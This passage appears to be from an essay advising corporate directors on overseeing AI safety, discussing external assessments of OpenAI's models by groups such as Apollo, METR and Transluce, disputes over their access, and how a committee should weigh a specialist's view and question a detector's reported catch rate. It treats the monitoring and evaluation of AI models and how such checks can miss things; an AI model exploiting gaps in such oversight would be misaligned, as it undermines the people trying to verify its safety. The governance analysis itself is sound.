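Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say over who does much of the assessing and whom the assessors talk to. Goldman's novice would want to know that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' published terms support most of the complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, is glad the pilots are happening with credible partners but thinks they plainly don't meet the pledge. He is right on both counts. The pledge was for access like an employee's, but the assessors can't read Slack as employees can.

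In early December the disagreement reached Apollo, one of the assessors. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the agreed scope as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the arrangement. He said the initial access covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If it does, a committee should treat the question as open and not assume that the model passed.

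These experts are still more useful to a director than a second opinion from another OpenAI employee. They don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, and their reputations elsewhere depend on being right. But Goldman's point about independence applies to them too. The four answer different questions, so four favourable reports would not be four separate confirmations that OpenAI's models are safe. thezvi notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. It also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which a director would want to know when reading Goodfire's findings.

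Time also limits what outsiders can find. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site. Mother Jones quotes them acknowledging that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A director can ask any assessor how much of the evidence humans have read.

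OpenAI's own directors are better placed than the public to use these reports. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models, and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. The members could ask for the same arrangement with the other three assessors. They could also ask each one privately what it wanted to see but didn't get.

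### One expert among several directors

Letting the committee's own specialist decide, which at OpenAI would mean Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, would be easiest for a director but would be the excessive deference that Gesser and colleagues warn about. It would reduce the challenge and debate that oversight needs.

The hypothetical specialist in the last section caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims. If everyone else on the committee defers to her, the other four get through. Suppose four literate colleagues each have a one in four chance of spotting any claim she missed, independently of one another. The chance that all four miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so on average about 1.3 of the four claims would get through. In practice their errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The colleagues can help only if they assess each claim before they know what she thinks of it.

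If each director writes down a probability forecast before the specialist speaks, the specialist can't unintentionally set everyone else's answer, and the committee can see where its members disagree. She should explain her reasoning last. She can also run the explanation checks for her colleagues, although somebody else should sometimes run one on her, particularly if she left research a few years ago.

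A board without specialists can hire advisers when necessary, and the law generally protects directors who rely on well-chosen advisers in good faith. But directors still have to know what to ask, because advisers answer the questions they are given. If a director asks "Is the 2% figure accurate?", an excellent expert may truthfully say yes, because the detector did flag 2% of the attempts. The director has to know enough to ask what the detector missed, and to notice if the reply is about something else.
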